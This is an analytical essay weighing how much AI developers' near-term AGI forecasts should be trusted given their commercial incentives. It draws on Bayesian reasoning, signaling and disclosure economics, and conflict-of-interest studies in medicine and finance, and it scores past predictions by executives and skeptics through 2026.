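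Events in 2026 somewhat favor Clark. In October, shortly before the share sale, the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei, accusing him of an "alarmist approach" and "panic-inducing commentary". Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, quotes Moreno asking how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product "could ultimately lead to their extinction". Anthropic later set aside up to 20% of the offering for ordinary investors, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.

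As evidence, Moreno cited Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company who put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. He also cited Amodei's own estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, about 42 times Anthropic's revenue. He wanted Amodei to say more about national security and the benefits of AI.

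Moreno thinks the warnings and the share sale contradict each other, which is close to the reverse of the charge that alarm is a sales technique. The sale then broke every record, so the warnings evidently didn't frighten investors away. But the result doesn't show that the warnings attracted them, because investors also had the company's extraordinary revenue growth to consider.

Warnings may be a marketing strategy, but they also help people who want to stop the companies, and they have made the companies powerful enemies in both parties. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders reminded Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg of their companies' past statements, including OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" if its models reached a critical threshold without strong safeguards. Sanders said that moment had come, demanded a pause, and threatened action in the Senate if they refused. The same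 month, Amodei defended himself against the complaint that his messages were feeding a public backlash, and conceded that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

### Dates in the safety documents

Most of the evidence for the charge comes from places where one would expect salesmanship. AI Now and Belsunces Gonçalves rely on blog posts, essays, interviews, press reports and Senate testimony. To connect a date in a safety document to a commercial aim, a critic would want different evidence, such as an email asking the authors to bring the date forward before a funding round, or a draft in which the date changed after executives reviewed it. Neither work presents such evidence.

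In their Google DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues call powerful AI by 2030 no more than "plausible", which is of little use as a sales pitch. Google may have welcomed headlines that presented this as a prediction, but if it had wanted them, it could have asked the researchers for firmer wording.

Anthropic's submission to the White House, which the company published, is the closest thing to a direct link between near dates and a developer's interests. In it, Anthropic gives the date as a reason for the government to help provide the electricity that Anthropic and its competitors need. The submission is a policy document, not a technical safety plan, and a company that sincerely expected powerful AI by 2027 would make the same request. Still, it is the document in which Anthropic had the most to gain from being believed, and it contains the least hedged sentence about timing that the company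 sent to the government.

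## How much a statement by an interested party should count

Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI could emerge by late 2026 or 2027. It had a motive to name a near date, which is a reason to trust the date less, but it also knew things about its own models that its readers didn't, which makes the date more credible. Economists have studied this combination for decades, because sellers usually know more than buyers about what they are selling. Researchers in medicine and finance have measured how much a financial interest changes what experts report.

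### What developers can see

A company usually finishes training a model months before releasing it, so its staff work with systems that nobody outside has tried. They also see training curves, which plot a model's errors against the compute spent on training it. If the errors keep falling as expected in an unusually large run, the scaling trend is probably holding, and if the curve flattens, the company knows long before its customers do. Staff can also see internal productivity data, such as how much of the company's code AI writes and how much faster researchers finish experiments with its help. Those figures are better evidence of whether AI is about to speed up AI research than almost any public test score.

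In his January essay, Amodei appealed to evidence that outsiders haven't seen. Defenders of the developers conclude that outsiders should move their estimates toward the developers' dates. If people who have seen the evidence expect AGI sooner than people who haven't, perhaps the evidence supports an earlier date.

An outsider can't simply accept a developer's statement that AGI is near. The company decides which internal results to describe, and a company with disappointing results could make the same hopeful statement. But dismissing the statement altogether also requires a fairly strong assumption, that the company would have said the same thing however its models had performed.

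Private evidence is more useful for forecasting near dates than distant ones. A developer that sees its models six months before the public does has an advantage in forecasting the next year. For a date four years away, those six months cover an eighth of the period, and the developer has to extrapolate over the rest like everyone else. So private evidence is a better reason to believe Anthropic's 2027 date than Google DeepMind's 2030 date. A reader who has already taken Epoch AI's published findings into account would count them twice by giving DeepMind's date more weight for citing them.

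### Likelihood ratios

Probability theory has a standard rule for how much a statement should change a reader's mind. It uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the statement = odds before × (probability of the statement if true ÷ probability of the statement if false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It depends on how differently the speaker would behave in the two cases, and the speaker's honesty matters only if it affects that difference.

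Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, and a company with a stake in the matter would announce a near date with probability 0.9 if AGI is coming by then and 0.6 if it isn't. The announcement is then 1.5 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. In 100 such situations, AGI arrives by 2030 in 30, and the company announces a near date in 27 of them. It also announces one in 42 of the 70 situations where AGI doesn't arrive by then. Since 27 of the 69 announcements are right, hearing one raises the reader's estimate from 30% to about 39%.

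A speaker without a stake might publish the near date with probability 0.8 if it is true and only 0.2 if it is false.

| Speaker (invented numbers) | Publishes if true | Publishes if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a stake | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Speaker without a stake | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 63% |
| Company that would publish regardless | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30% |

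A motive therefore weakens a company's statement as evidence but does not refute it. Even in the last row, where the statement provides no evidence, the reader's belief only falls back to 30%. To push it lower, a critic would have to show that the company is more likely to announce a near date when it is false than when it is true, perhaps because firms whose research has stalled need money most. That could happen, but it is a much more specific accusation than saying the company has something to gain.

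Critics and defenders disagree mostly about the 0.6, the probability that the company would make the statement even if it were false, which nobody can measure directly. If it were 0.3, the company's statement would raise belief to 56%, and if it were 0.85, to only 31%.

With the same numbers, if three companies independently published near dates, the ratio would be 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, and belief would reach 59%. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have similar incentives, read the same research and hire from the same pool of people, so the second and third statements add much less than the first. A company publishes no near date in 3 of the 30 cases where AGI is coming and in 28 of the 70 where it isn't, so its silence should cut belief to about 10%. In this example, silence from the speaker without a stake has exactly the same effect. If OpenAI announced that AGI looked 15 years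 off, its financial interest would be no reason to doubt it.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who advises a receiver whose decision affects them both, when the two want somewhat different things. In the model, the sender reveals at most which of several ranges the truth falls in, and the messages can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

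Precise honesty can't last if a company wants the public to act as if AGI were closer than it is. Suppose it wants a difference of two years. If readers took every date at face value, the company would name a date two years too early. Readers would learn to add two years, the company would then subtract more, and so on.

*Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course (Wolitzky 2024) gives a formula for a simple version of the model, which can be applied to AGI dates. This example assumes that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, that the company knows when, and that both sides dislike errors in proportion to their square. If the company wants readers to expect AGI two years earlier than it will arrive, it can send at most two believable messages, "within 14 years" and "later than that". Readers who hear the first expect AGI in 7 years on average, and readers who hear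 the second expect it in 17. A company that knows the answer is 14 wants readers to believe 12, which is five years from either average, so it has no reason to prefer one message to the other. With a bias of one year, up to three messages are possible. With a bias of five years or more, the company's statements can't convey any information.

These numbers are invented too, but the pattern is relevant to the real dates. If Anthropic's "late 2026 or early 2027" were cheap talk, readers should give its precision very little weight and take it to mean something like "fairly soon". It would tell them about as much as the vague phrase in DeepMind's blog post, "within the coming years".

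Wolitzky also covers the extreme case, in which the sender always wants the receiver to choose the same one of two actions, whatever the truth is. The receiver should then ignore the message and keep their original belief. Some critics think AI companies belong in this case (the last row of the table), arguing that no chief executive who depends on investors would say that AGI is far away.

AI companies probably aren't in quite that position, because investors aren't their only audience. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of research on what firms choose to reveal, cites models in which a manager becomes more credible by speaking to two groups that react differently to the same news. A near date attracts investors, but it also draws attention from senators who want to pause or regulate the company, as it did for Amodei and Altman this year. The survey also cites a model in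 which concern for reputation can make a manager who reports repeatedly fully honest. That concern should restrain a company somewhat when its predicted window closes soon, as Anthropic's does. It should restrain a company less when the date is in 2030, since the money comes in years before anyone can check the prediction.

Lying is also riskier in some statements than in others. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from lying without consequence to being unable to lie. Anthropic's prospectus carries legal liability, so it is some way toward the second end. Essays and interviews are usually closer to the first. Even in a regulated filing, though, forward-looking claims are the hardest to check, as Verrecchia notes, and an AGI date is almost entirely forward-looking.

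### Costly signals

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explained how a person with private knowledge can be believed without being able to prove it. In Spence's example, employers can't tell productive workers, who produce 2 units, from unproductive ones, who produce 1, and anyone can claim to be productive. But each unit of education costs a productive worker 0.5 and an unproductive worker 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, the productive worker studies, because 2 − 0.75 is more than 1, and the unproductive worker doesn't, because 2 − 1.5 is less than 1. Employers can then rely on the diploma as evidence of productivity, even if the education taught nobody anything useful.

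An expensive action shows that a company expects AGI soon only if the action would cost more for a company that doesn't. Suppose that convincing the public of a near date is worth 10 units to a company, and that some action would cost it 6 if it expected AGI soon and 15 if it didn't. Only a company that expected AGI soon would take the action. If the action cost 6 either way, both kinds of company would take it, and the public would learn nothing about what either expected.

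The companies' huge spending on data centers is ambiguous evidence that they believe in near-term AGI. Such spending would be ruinous for a company that privately expected AI to stagnate, but a company that merely expected strong demand for ordinary AI products might spend nearly as much. The spending therefore distinguishes optimists about AI from pessimists better than it distinguishes companies that expect AGI in 2028 from those that expect it in 2045. A company would give better evidence that it believed in a near date if it gave up revenue now in a way that made sense only if very powerful systems were close.

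A costly signal is also evidence only of what the company believes, since a company that is sincerely wrong will send it as readily as one that is right. Such signals can therefore count as evidence against lying, but they do little to rule out self-deception or to address the point about whom the companies hire.

### What withheld evidence implies

A company that has impressive private evidence could publish it, so people are naturally suspicious when it doesn't. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately formalized this suspicion. Their argument applies when a seller can withhold information but can't falsify it, as with audited accounts or a test that others can repeat. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) starts with a case much like Anthropic's share sale, in which investors considering a new offering watch "an impressive demonstration" of the firm's technology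 and have to wonder what it left out.

Suppose companies run an internal test with possible scores from 1 to 5, all equally likely. If every company kept quiet, readers would assume the average, 3. Companies with a 4 or a 5 would therefore do better by publishing. Readers would then know that a silent company had a 1, 2 or 3, and would assume 2, so a company with a 3 would publish as well. Readers would then assume a silent company had 1.5 on average, so a company with a 2 would also publish. In the end only companies with a 1 stay silent, and readers can infer their score from their silence.

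Applied to AGI, this argument is quite damaging to the private-evidence view. If the developers had striking evidence that AGI was close, they would show it, so the fact that they only allude to it suggests it isn't very striking.

The argument weakens when disclosure helps competitors. Darrough (1993) notes that detailed information about new products tells shareholders about a firm's prospects but may also reveal its strategy to rivals, a loss that economists call a proprietary cost. Suppose that, in the example, publishing harms a company as much as losing 1.75 points of reputation would. A company with a 5 still gains slightly by publishing, because 3.25 is better than the 3 that readers would otherwise assume. But a company with a 4 would be left with 2.25, which is worse than the 2.5 that readers now assume about silent companies. The process can stop there, leaving good results hidden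 along with bad ones.

Frontier AI developers have unusually strong competitive reasons to keep their results private. A training curve can show rivals whether a method works before they have spent anything on it, and the better the result, the more they gain from seeing it. A company that had found a way to make AI systems do research by themselves would have good reason not to publish the details, both to protect its lead and for safety.

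According to Verrecchia, a silent firm is also protected when outsiders are unsure whether it has the information at all. Readers can't penalize a company for hiding a measurement it may never have made. This probably applies to some productivity data, since it is hard to estimate well how much AI speeds up a whole laboratory. It hardly applies to training curves, because every developer has them.

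The need for secrecy doesn't justify withholding all evidence. Verrecchia notes that the competitive harm from disclosure can fade with time, so a company could publish two-year-old training curves and internal forecasts without losing much to competitors, and let readers compare them with later results. It could also show current evidence to outsiders who agree to keep the details confidential, as some developers have begun to do. A company that refused to do either would deserve more of the suspicion that Grossman and Milgrom's argument supports.

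Readers may not be suspicious enough of what an interested party leaves out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which senders could reveal information to receivers or withhold it. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were too trusting about what had been withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. The public gets almost no such feedback about what AI companies hold back.

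### Industry-sponsored medical research

Medicine has the best measurements of how financial interest affects research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who had paid for them. Industry-sponsored studies reported favorable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favorable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported favorable effectiveness results, we would expect about 63 or 64 of every 100 sponsored studies to report them. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

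Sloppy methods don't seem to be the cause. The sponsored studies did as well as the others on the usual checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their results only 83% as often as those of the other studies.

A comparison like Cochrane's can't rule out innocent explanations, such as companies sponsoring trials of better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by examining psychiatric drug trials that compared the same drugs but had different sponsors. The antidepressant Effexor came out ahead of its rival Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

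Across all the antidepressants and antipsychotics in the data, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial (0.17 standard deviations, on a base of 0.35), and it was 73% more likely to be the best drug in the trial. Most of the effect arose because trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published. The effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance.

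### Stock analysts with a conflict of interest

Stock analysts are in some ways closer to AI executives, because they make predictions. An investment bank earns fees for bringing a company to the stock market, and its analysts may then advise the public on whether to buy the shares. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) compared "buy" recommendations from analysts at those banks with those from analysts at unconnected brokers. The stocks recommended by the connected analysts did worse before, at the time of and after the recommendation. Investors allowed for some of the bias but not all.

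Agrawal and Chen (2008) point out in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* that an analyst may feel pressure to please companies the bank hopes to win as clients, as well as its existing clients. An academic who hopes for a job or a grant from an AI developer has a similar interest, so "no financial stake" is a harder condition to meet than it sounds.

Bias can also come from selection rather than pressure. Companies may choose banks whose analysts already like them, in which case the analysts are sincere. An investor should discount the recommendation either way, but removing the fees wouldn't fix the bias, because sincere analysts would be just as enthusiastic without them. The same is true of AI researchers who joined a company because they already expected AGI soon.

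Spindler (2006), in *Conflict or Credibility*, defends the conflicted analysts with something like the private-evidence view. Companies often had good news but risked being sued by investors if they announced it themselves and it turned out wrong. Spindler argues that friendly analysts passed on this inside information credibly, and that markets benefited. Interested parties do often have relevant knowledge, but Michaely and Womack's results count against Spindler's argument, at least for newly listed companies, because the stocks recommended by the analysts with better access did worse.

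### Applying these findings to AGI dates

The medical ratios can't go straight into the likelihood formula. A ratio of 1.27 compares sponsored studies with independent ones, whereas the formula requires an estimate of how often a company would announce a near date if it were true and how often if it were false. The fairly mild discount that the ratio implies could also easily be too small for AI companies' dates. A drug trial has a protocol, a control group and an outcome that other researchers can measure again, while a forecast of AGI has few of those constraints. There is also no independent laboratory that trained the same model and reached its own view, and Oostrom's study depended on that kind of comparison. Stock recommendations can be checked against market prices within months, and there are enough of them to average over, whereas AGI by 2030 is a single event that will either happen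 or not.

The ways bias arises in medicine seem to carry over to AI companies better than the size of the bias does. Much of the distortion in medicine came from deciding what to publish, and AI companies have at least as much freedom to choose which internal results they mention. Cochrane also found a gap between results and conclusions, which resembles the gap between Anthropic's White House submission and its more confident web announcement. The body of the document therefore deserves more weight than the press release when assessing an AI company's date.

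Registering trials in advance, the remedy used in medicine, may also work for AI developers. Registration helped because it committed researchers before they knew a trial's results. A developer could similarly promise to publish certain internal measurements every six months, whatever they showed, along with its staff's forecasts for the next set. The developer would still have a stake in the answer, but readers would no longer have to guess what it had left out.

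## Earlier predictions by developers and by skeptics

The last section's calculation depends on the chance that a company would announce a near date even if it were false. Nobody has measured that chance, and past predictions are the most obvious evidence for estimating it. Several of the developers' deadlines have passed, and models can now do some things that skeptics had said were out of reach.

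For developers and skeptics alike, the table lists each prediction, its deadline, what had happened by December 2026, and whether the speaker admitted a miss.

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome | Miss admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed | No |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "We expect" powerful AI | Early 2027 | Open | Not due |
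| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed | None known |
| Altman, January 2025 | First AI agents "may" join the workforce | End of 2025 | Disputed | None known |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that find new insights "likely" | End of 2026 | Came true | – |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Intern-level research assistant | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements | – |
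| Hassabis, March 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Open; he now says sooner | Not due |
| Legg, 2011 | 50% chance of human-level AI | 2028 | Open | Not due |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | Text alone will never teach a model how objects move with a table | None | Wrong | None known |
| Marcus, January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | End of 2025 | Came true | – |
| Marcus, on a July 2025 forecast | AI solving major open problems in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | None | Wrong | None known |

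### Amodei's 90% of code

Amodei made the best-known of these predictions in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. Only the 90 percent prediction is a firm forecast. A caption in Fortune (2025) omitted the "may" and reported him as saying that AI would write all code within a year.

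He didn't say whose code he meant. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research assessed the most charitable version of the prediction, which is about Anthropic's own code. Seven months after the prediction, he estimated that AI wrote around half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared projects. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting single-use scripts would bring the total closer to 90%, but most people wouldn't interpret the prediction that way.

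Amodei judged his own prediction more favorably. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. Later he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly", though news articles repeated his first answer.

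This bothered Greenblatt more than the miss did. He decided not to put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff statements, although he still believes specific claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models. By Greenblatt's scoring, the miss itself counted fairly little against Amodei. A range of three to six months implies perhaps a 65% chance that the prediction comes true within six months, so Amodei had given about a 35% chance to what happened. Greenblatt thinks he himself would have given it a little more than twice that probability.

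He expected the 90% mark to take nine to fifteen months, so between December 2025 and June 2026. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that models were producing "most of the code at major AI companies", which is a weaker claim than 90%. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had estimated only 20 to 30%, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. Krishna was also wrong, at least for Anthropic, because his estimate was too low.

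Even if the 90% prediction had come true, it would have meant less than it sounds, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Greenblatt guessed that engineers with AI writing 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive. Amodei has since made a more ambitious prediction, with a deadline next month. AI Productivity reports that in January 2026 he put the industry six to twelve months from AI doing "most, maybe all" of software engineering from start to finish.

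### Anthropic's date and Greenblatt's milestones

Anthropic predicted powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, a period that has now begun. In November 2025, Greenblatt proposed a test for the prediction in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He took powerful AI to mean systems that could do virtually all the research at an AI company without human help, most of the remote scientific research at any one company in most fields, and most remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by July 2027, he will count the prediction as false. He gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

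Greenblatt assumes that Anthropic's "we expect" means a 50% chance of powerful AI arriving in time, and he put the chance at 6%. If that reading is right and powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, the likelihood ratio is 94 to 50 in Greenblatt's favor, or about 1.9. If it does arrive, the ratio is 50 to 6 in Anthropic's favor, or about 8. So a hit would be strong evidence for Anthropic's judgment, while a miss would be fairly weak evidence against it.

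Greenblatt also knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI that soon, although he thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later. This counts against the private-evidence view. Many of those colleagues presumably see much the same internal results, so those results can't be very clear evidence for early 2027.

Anthropic hadn't said what milestones to expect along the way, so Greenblatt worked backward from a system that finishes training in March 2027. He took the sequence of events from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, and compressed the timeline to about 60% of its original length. The milestones are his guess at what Anthropic must believe, and Anthropic never endorsed them.

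| Proposed date | Milestone | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes day-long tasks; people write little code by hand | Partly met: Amodei said in January that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote code |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI usually completes two-week tasks | Probably missed: at OpenAI, most successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours still needed a person to step in |
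| September 2026 | 5 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks of many months and, with some management, does a junior engineer's job | Mostly missed: OpenAI claimed an "intern" for tasks of up to a few days |
| October or November 2026 | AI usually completes huge but easily checked software projects, such as rewriting a compiler | Roughly met, months early |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | No public sign of it |
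| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research | Not due |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Not due |

The grades rely heavily on OpenAI's figures, and Anthropic may be further along. The speed-ups are especially hard to judge. Greenblatt evidently doubted that Anthropic's Mythos model had made the company's staff four times as productive. He wrote in the title of a later post, included in the reading list for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that he would expect powerful AI much sooner if it really had. If the figure were right, Anthropic would have met the June milestone for speed.

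Progress was fastest where a computer can check the answer. By early 2026 AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, though not flawlessly. That April, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%.

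A rough calculation suggests that overall progress was still well short of what Anthropic's date required. Greenblatt's timeline fits 27 months of the *AI 2027* scenario into 17, so AI had to advance about 1.6 times as fast as in the scenario. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the actual pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's, or about half the required speed. That figure is an average since early 2025, and the recent pace may be faster.

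Greenblatt's own forecast was also too slow. He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March 2026 row of the table, and he expected AI companies' annualized revenue to reach about $100 billion by May 2027. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in July 2026. In November 2025, Greenblatt had said that if progress fell between his forecast and Anthropic's, he would shorten his timelines and Anthropic should lengthen its own. He publicly shortened his in April.

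Amodei's 2026 comments are harder to read as an admission. In an interview titled *We are near the end of the exponential*, he said the technology had advanced about as he expected, plus or minus "a year or two here and there". A two-year error would be small in a ten-year forecast, but Anthropic's March 2025 forecast covered only about two years.

### Musk, Altman and Hassabis

Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, has the worst record of the developers here. He said that AGI might come as soon as 2025 or 2026, according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025). He also predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) marks that prediction as missed, and it was wrong on any reasonable reading of "smarter than any human".

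The same website lists Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. That seems a little harsh, because Altman wrote that they "may", and programmers were handing whole tasks to coding agents that year. His late-2024 suggestion that AGI might arrive in 2025 was plainly wrong, if he meant it seriously. He did better in June 2025, when he wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems able to find new insights. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

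OpenAI also aimed to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, according to Bellan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (2025). That month, it announced that it had met the goal. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) complained that the company had set the goal, defined it, measured its own performance and published the result.

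Some of the evidence is good. OpenAI reported that by mid-August, agents in its research organization were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, and fewer people were asking colleagues for technical help. But the workday figure doesn't measure how much the agents produced. Researchers were also running more experiments, though OpenAI notes that they had much more computing power than before. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and over half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Real interns need supervision too, so these interventions don't disqualify the system. OpenAI probably met its target on time, though by a definition that suited the company.

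Hassabis's forecasts can't be graded yet, but he now expects AGI sooner than he once did. In March 2025 he expected it in five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035. By October 2026 he had shortened an estimate of three to five years to two to three years (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*), or roughly 2028 to 2029. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*).

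Hassabis has moved his predicted dates for AGI earlier, contrary to the common joke that AGI is always the same number of years away. A simple explanation is that he saw the same rapid progress that led Greenblatt to shorten his timelines. A need for investors' money doesn't explain the change very well, since Google can pay for his research.

### Legg's 2028

Shane Legg's forecast is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether sales motives lead developers to predict early dates. In 2011 Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He was already building up DeepMind, so he had some stake, but Google didn't own the company yet.

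Legg's date predates the company. Al Fin's 2009 blog post *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* records Legg expecting human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. In 2023 Legg told TIME that he had settled on the date more than two decades earlier, when he was a software engineer and had just read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took it seriously enough to go back to university and study AI.

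Legg's view was unusual even among people who thought about the subject. Alexander Kruel, who interviewed him in 2011, put similar questions to 37 experts in all. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* gives 2035 as the median date for a 50% chance of AGI among those who answered fully, seven years later than Legg's date.

Google's share price today can't explain a forecast Legg made around 2000, but commercial motives could help explain why he has kept it, and what it refers to may have changed. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories, three to six years later. Kruel's question was about AI roughly as good as humans at science and mathematics, among other things. If Legg had something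 like full AGI in mind in 2011, his forecast has slipped by several years even though the date is still 2028. It's hard to tell, because he called "human level" a rather vague term at the time.

The deadline for one of Legg's 2011 predictions has passed. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019, researchers had built systems that learned these abilities separately, but no single system combined them. DeepMind's Gato, which arguably came close, appeared in 2022, so Legg's prediction was roughly right but a few years too early.

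### The skeptics' record

Skeptics rarely give deadlines, but when they say something is impossible, they can be proved wrong as soon as somebody does it. In January 2022 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the podcaster Lex Fridman an example of something language models would never learn, which was that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He thought that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text wouldn't know it. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move.

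Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. He was also badly wrong about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the kind of progress AI has since made on open problems, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. By October 2026, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who co-founded the careers group 80,000 Hours, had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he had given AI only a 7% chance of this sort of achievement by the end of 2027.

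Marcus has done much better with short-term predictions. On the first day of 2025 he predicted that AGI wouldn't arrive that year, contradicting Musk, and that companies would hype AI agents without making them reliable. The first prediction was right and the second was mostly right.

Marcus's best-known claim may be impossible to grade. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* quotes him saying that "pure scaling will not get us to AGI". Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), on giving models more time to think, and on software that lets models act as agents. If this mixture leads to AGI, Marcus can still say that it wasn't pure scaling, even if his opponents argue that it was mostly scaling.

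Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, called AGI "overhyped" in 2025, according to Goldman. That isn't a prediction either, because investors might have expected too much in 2025 even if AGI comes in 2029. Gizmodo went further and asserted that large language models can't reach AGI. That may still be true, but the claim rules out so little in any particular year that even the surprises of 2026 don't contradict it.

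The skeptics were most accurate when they predicted that something big wouldn't happen within a year, and least accurate when they named an ability that the technology would never have.

### When executives stopped saying AGI

In the middle of 2025 the most enthusiastic executives began to play down the term AGI. Altman had been confident in January that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but he now told CNBC that it was "not a super-useful term". Schmidt had predicted AGI within three to five years in April, and by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Goldman connects the change to OpenAI's release that month of GPT-5, which disappointed people who had expected a breakthrough.

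The change lasted into early 2026. Gizmodo quotes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, calling the term AGI "outdated" and Benioff calling it marketing "hypnosis". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that AGI, as defined in the company's contract with OpenAI, would come soon.

On the simple version of the incentive account, talk of imminent AGI brings in money, so companies with enormous bills should have kept talking about it. Critics can adjust the account to explain the change. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman that avoiding the term helped OpenAI avoid regulation, and that it was "smarter for them to just talk about AGI in private with their investors". Shay Boloor, a market strategist, thought investors had begun to reward results instead of visions. Either could be right, but in early 2025 neither explanation would have let us predict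 which way the executives would turn.

The companies also used the term "AGI" much less, but made almost no change to their near-term dates. OpenAI announced its targets for 2026 and 2028 in October 2025, while companies were moving away from the term. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who had always disliked the term, still saw a decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years. A critic's estimate of how far hype had fallen would therefore depend on whether they measured it by use of the term or by the dates.

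The episode also gives little support to the view that executives base their predictions on private evidence. If unpublished results had guided them, they should have grown more excited shortly before the rapid progress of 2026. Instead, several executives became more cautious after a disappointing public release, as outsiders did. By November 2026 the mood had reversed, and Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts were saying superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

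### Problems with keeping score

AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions by August 2026 and found one correct, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This 20% success rate is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because even forecasters who are right half the time would get one or none out of five about 19% of the time. The site also picks "the loudest public predictions", which are probably less accurate than ordinary ones.

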